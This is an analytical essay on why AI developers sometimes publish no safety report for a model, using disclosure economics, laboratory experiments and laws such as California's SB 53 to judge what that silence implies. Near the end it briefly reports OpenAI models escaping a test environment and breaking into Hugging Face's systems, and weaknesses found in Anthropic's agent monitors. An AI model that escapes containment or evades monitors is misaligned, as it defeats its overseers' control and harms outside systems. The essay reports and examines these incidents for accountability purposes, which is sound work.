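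The practical consequences were probably small. OpenAI already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking "High" for both biology and hacking, and had the matching safeguards in place. A better score from Pro would have changed little unless it came close to the next level, "Critical". The more important unknowns are how close Pro came to Critical in hacking, and whether it came closer to High in AI self-improvement, a rating OpenAI had ruled out for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for Critical hacking ability using setups with a lot of computing power, which it hadn't included in the March tests.

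Under a policy of writing no card for Pro, the card would be missing whether Pro is safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio of its absence is close to 1. The ratio could be somewhat higher, because OpenAI decides case by case which Pro results to collect and report. But in April the company published a Pro score that had passed an expert baseline, though only in the text and not on the chart. This is modest evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply suppress unwelcome Pro results.

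OpenAI disclosed several smaller gaps in the March card. It had never run GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of 15 simulated hacking operations, so it counted those as failures and labeled the resulting 47% a lower bound. Passing all four would have raised the score to 73%. It explained that infrastructure problems had prevented it from reporting one of GPT-5.3-Codex's scores. On the test of hard-to-find biological knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below the experts when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and above them when it counted refusals as successes. A similar note about Pro would have answered much of the criticism.

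### Three missing reports in 2025

Three releases in 2025 had drawn the same complaint.

| Model | Released | Explanation at the time | What appeared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | Google had tested it, and a report was "forthcoming" | A short model card in mid-April |
| GPT-4.1 | April | OpenAI didn't consider it a frontier model | No system card, but some safety results on an OpenAI web page in May |
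| Grok 4 | July | None from xAI, though an adviser said it had run tests | A model card in August |

Google at first delivered less than it had promised. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes a pledge that Google and other companies made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google first said on April 2 that the report for its latest model was coming, but it still hadn't published one a week later. OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research weeks after release.

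xAI didn't answer questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

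Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had both been tested before their safety reports were published. The delay still mattered, because people were using both models before outsiders could read about the risks.

How strongly a missing report suggests bad results also depends on how long it has been missing. Suppose developers publish 10% of good reports and 5% of bad ones within a week of release, and 90% and 50% within three months. After a week, 95% of bad reports and 90% of good ones are still missing, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. After three months, 50% of bad reports and 10% of good ones are missing, and the ratio is 5. Journalists usually write about a missing report in the first days or weeks, when its absence is least informative.

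### Why silence should unravel

Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing about a product's quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. It assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, can prove it at no cost, can't lie about it, and wants buyers to think as highly of the product as possible. It also assumes that buyers know all this.

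Suppose four developers have models with safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Readers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers expect every model to score the average, 50. The developer with the 80 is then underrated by 30 points, so it publishes. Readers now know that the others have 60, 40 and 20, so their estimate for each silent developer drops to 40. The developer with the 60 is now underrated too.

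| Scores still unpublished | What readers expect of a silent developer | Best unpublished score | Gain from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At the end, only the developer with the 20 is silent, and readers know why. Economists call this process unraveling. It needn't happen in steps, because developers and readers who understand the logic can go straight to the last row. If unraveling worked perfectly, no law would have to require safety reports, and a missing report would prove that the model was the worst of its kind.

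### What stops the unraveling

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop the process early. Suppose publishing costs each developer the equivalent of 15 points, because it takes staff time or gives rivals useful information. The developer that scored 80 still publishes, since it gets 80 − 15 = 65 from publishing and 50 from silence. The developer that scored 60 then gets 45 from publishing and 40 from silence, so it publishes too. But the developer that scored 40 would get 25 from publishing and 30 from silence, so it stays quiet. Readers who see no report can conclude that the score is 40 or 20, but not which.

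Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, express the general rule in one equation. If x is the true quality, c the cost of publishing and V the quality that readers expect of a silent developer, then the developer publishes when x − c is at least V, and

V = average of x among developers for which x < V + c

In the example, V is 30 and c is 15, so developers with scores below 45 stay silent. Those scores are 40 and 20, which average 30, as the equation requires.

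Bertomeu and colleagues also prove that a cost doesn't always stop the unraveling, particularly when very bad outcomes are common. If the worst score in the example were 0 instead of 20, the developer with the 40 would get 25 from publishing and only 20 from silence, because readers could confuse its model with the one that scored 0. It would therefore publish despite the cost.

Rerunning dozens of tests in GPT-5.4 Pro's expensive setting would probably have taken significant money and time, and OpenAI expected the results to be much like those it already had.

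Another obstacle is that readers may not know whether a result exists. Ronald Dye analyzed this case in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers have never run the test, whatever their model's quality, and can't prove that they haven't. A developer with a bad score can now stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Developers that scored 80 or 60 publish, and those that scored 40 or 20 keep quiet. Two-thirds of the silent developers never ran the test, and the average score of all the silent developers' models would be about 43. Silence raises the probability that a model is the worst kind from 25% to only 33%.

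Hendrycks's statement about Grok 4 matters because once readers believe that a developer has run the test, they can no longer explain its silence by assuming it hasn't. In the example, this lowers a silent developer's expected score from 43 to 20. An adviser who says that tests took place but gives no results may therefore make the silence look worse, unless the results follow soon.

This also gives developers a reason not to test, because a company that never measures something can truthfully say it has no result to publish. Nobody has shown that OpenAI skipped tests of GPT-5.4 Pro for this reason, but a policy of relying on proxies limits what outsiders can learn in the same way.

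Bertomeu and colleagues treat Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations as special cases of one model, in which each company has its own cost of disclosure that outsiders can't see. The model treats a company with no result to disclose as having an infinite cost. They fitted the model to companies' forecasts of their own earnings and found that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Many published forecasts contained bad news, which simpler models with no variation in cost would rule out. A bad result in a system card therefore doesn't prove that everything the developer left out was worse.

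Some details are also too dangerous to publish. OpenAI describes the section of its GPT-5.4 card on safeguards against hacking as a public summary of an internal report, which contains information that could help attackers. The commitments that Google, xAI and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 also allow companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

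A missing result can be informative even when the developer had an honest safety reason for withholding it. If developers withhold results only when a model turns out to be dangerously good at biology, every missing result points to a dangerous model. The absence is uninformative only if developers withhold the same details whatever they find. Safety concerns are also a better reason to leave out a method or an example than a whole report. A developer can usually say that it ran a biology test and which risk level the model reached without helping anyone build a weapon.

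### How people read silence

Unraveling also needs skeptical readers. If readers think too well of silent developers, those with poor results gain by keeping quiet.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a test of this with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired people at random and showed one of them, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other person, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Reporting was free, and everyone knew that the sender had a number, so neither Verrecchia's nor Dye's explanation applied.

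Senders with high numbers behaved as the theory predicts, reporting more than 90% of 4s and 5s and over 80% of 3s. In theory, senders should also have reported every 2, but they reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s.

Senders who hid a 2 were right to, because receivers weren't skeptical enough. Without feedback between rounds, receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. The reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7. With no information, the best guess would have been 3, so receivers lowered their guesses by a little over half as much as they should have. When Jin and colleagues asked afterward, receivers knew that senders hid nearly all the 1s but underestimated how often they reported the 2s and 3s.

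Feedback made a large difference. In sessions where everyone learned the true number after each round, guesses about hidden numbers averaged 1.9, and behavior eventually reached the full unraveling that the theory predicts. Taking turns as sender and receiver didn't help by itself. Near the end of some sessions, Jin and colleagues showed people how often senders had reported each number, but this didn't produce full unraveling either.

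Readers of system cards rarely get the kind of feedback that worked. If a developer withholds a bad result, the public may learn of it years later or never. Moviegoers get slightly better feedback because they eventually see the film. Even so, research cited by Jin and colleagues suggests that audiences don't fully account for studios hiding weaker movies from critics before release.

In the laboratory, a sender's silence justified strong suspicion because the sender always had a number and could report it for free. In AI, a reader who assumed the worst about every missing report would often be too harsh, so the experiment doesn't show that critics of AI developers are too trusting.

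*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on incomplete reports about AI systems. Each of 330 people recruited online faced 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

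Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones, so only a low label was conclusive. One group, shown one good system and nine bad ones, also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which was enough to identify the good one.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high label is bad | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with accuracy labels |
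|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

(The last column converts the study's figures, in which a correct answer earned 30 coins.)

Accuracy labels didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. With nine bad systems, full information added about three correct answers per ten decisions compared with names alone. Even then, people handed only 57.7% of the decisions to AI, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

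Without labels, people overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. This is less encouraging than the laboratory result, but these tasks were also harder to learn from because the pool of systems changed each time.

The study by Erlei and colleagues suggests that incomplete information can be useful if most products are good. A system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking is similarly incomplete information about GPT-5.4 Pro. But the study doesn't show how people interpret a company's decision to withhold information, because the researchers, not the sellers, decided what to disclose.

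### What a legal duty changes

A law can make silence rarer and more informative. In the example from the first section, developers kept quiet about 80% of bad results and 40% of good ones, so silence raised the probability of a bad result from 20% to 33%. Suppose a law cuts these figures to 10% and 2%. Fewer than 4% of developers would then be silent, but their silence would raise the probability of a bad result from 20% to 56%, because the likelihood ratio would be 5.

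California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Because $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

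According to the law firm O'Melveny, a transparency report is due for each "new or substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed its own report depends on that phrase. If Pro is GPT-5.4 Thinking run with more computing power, OpenAI can argue that it is neither. A critic can reply that the extra computing power may change what the system can do, which a risk assessment is supposed to cover.

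Such doubts weaken the inference again. Suppose that 20% of developers, whatever their results, believe that the law doesn't apply to a particular release, and the rest behave as before. Developers then stay silent after 28% of bad results and 22% of good ones. The ratio between these rates drops from 5 to 1.3, and the probability of a bad result after silence drops from 56% to about 24%. OpenAI made an argument of this kind for not writing a card for GPT-4.1. Outsiders often can't check such arguments, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

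The main document in Europe is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A developer can therefore comply with the code while publishing very little.

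| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | The public |
| Transparency report under SB 53 | The public, with permitted redactions |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 | The same office |
| Model report under the EU code | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

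From January 1, 2027, California must also publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but ZwillGen notes that these will contain only anonymized, combined information. The reports won't show which developer had an incident.

The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns a model that did have a published safety report. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for any model rated high in hacking ability, and that OpenAI had given this model that rating but apparently hadn't put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only if the model can also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it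 had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the law sets a very low bar because a company can choose its own safety plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. The Midas Project's claim remains an allegation, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published both documents. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have no such documents to check its conduct against.

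California is still working out how to apply SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. When a safety report is missing, an auditor can find out whether the developer ran a test, but the public usually can't.

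### When an outsider has seen the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 also had large gaps, but Anthropic explained them, and METR had seen the missing evidence. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing commercial secrecy and the risk of speeding up its rivals.

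Readers of this assessment know much more than readers who looked for a GPT-5.4 Pro card. They know that the evidence exists, who has seen it, what that person concluded and why the rest is secret. The conclusion was also uncomfortable for Anthropic, since faster progress leaves less time to make the models safe. METR also showed some independence by stating publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

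A rough calculation shows how much a report from a reviewer who has seen the hidden evidence should change a reader's estimate. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the evidence contradicts the published conclusion. Suppose also that the reviewer would publish the same conclusion 90% of the time if the evidence supported it, and 10% of the time if it didn't, because of a mistake or pressure from the company. After reading the reviewer's report, the reader should lower the chance of a contradiction to about 5%. A reader who thinks the reviewer was equally likely to publish that conclusion either way should stay at 30%.

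Readers can therefore take METR's estimate as the honest judgment of people who saw the data. But outsiders can't check the calculation, judge how wide the uncertainty should be, or tell whether the same methods would speed up another company. The finding that progress had sped up considerably deserves more trust than the exact factor of two.

The stated reason for the redactions is slight evidence that Anthropic's research sped up a lot rather than a little, because evidence about its methods would help rivals more if those methods worked well. But commercial secrecy could explain the redactions in either case.

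A reviewer's summary also covers only what the reviewer could examine. Charnock and colleagues describe two earlier reviews inside AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access some of the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a review that limited reported no problems, its summary would be much weaker evidence than one from a review with full access.

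Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep control of their reports, so that a company can remove sensitive details but not findings it dislikes. They also want reviewers to state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions, as METR did in its risk report earlier in the year. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

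An evaluator with that access could have settled most of the argument over GPT-5.4 Pro in a few sentences by stating whether OpenAI had tested Pro and whether the results differed materially from those in the published card. Neither statement would have helped an attacker.
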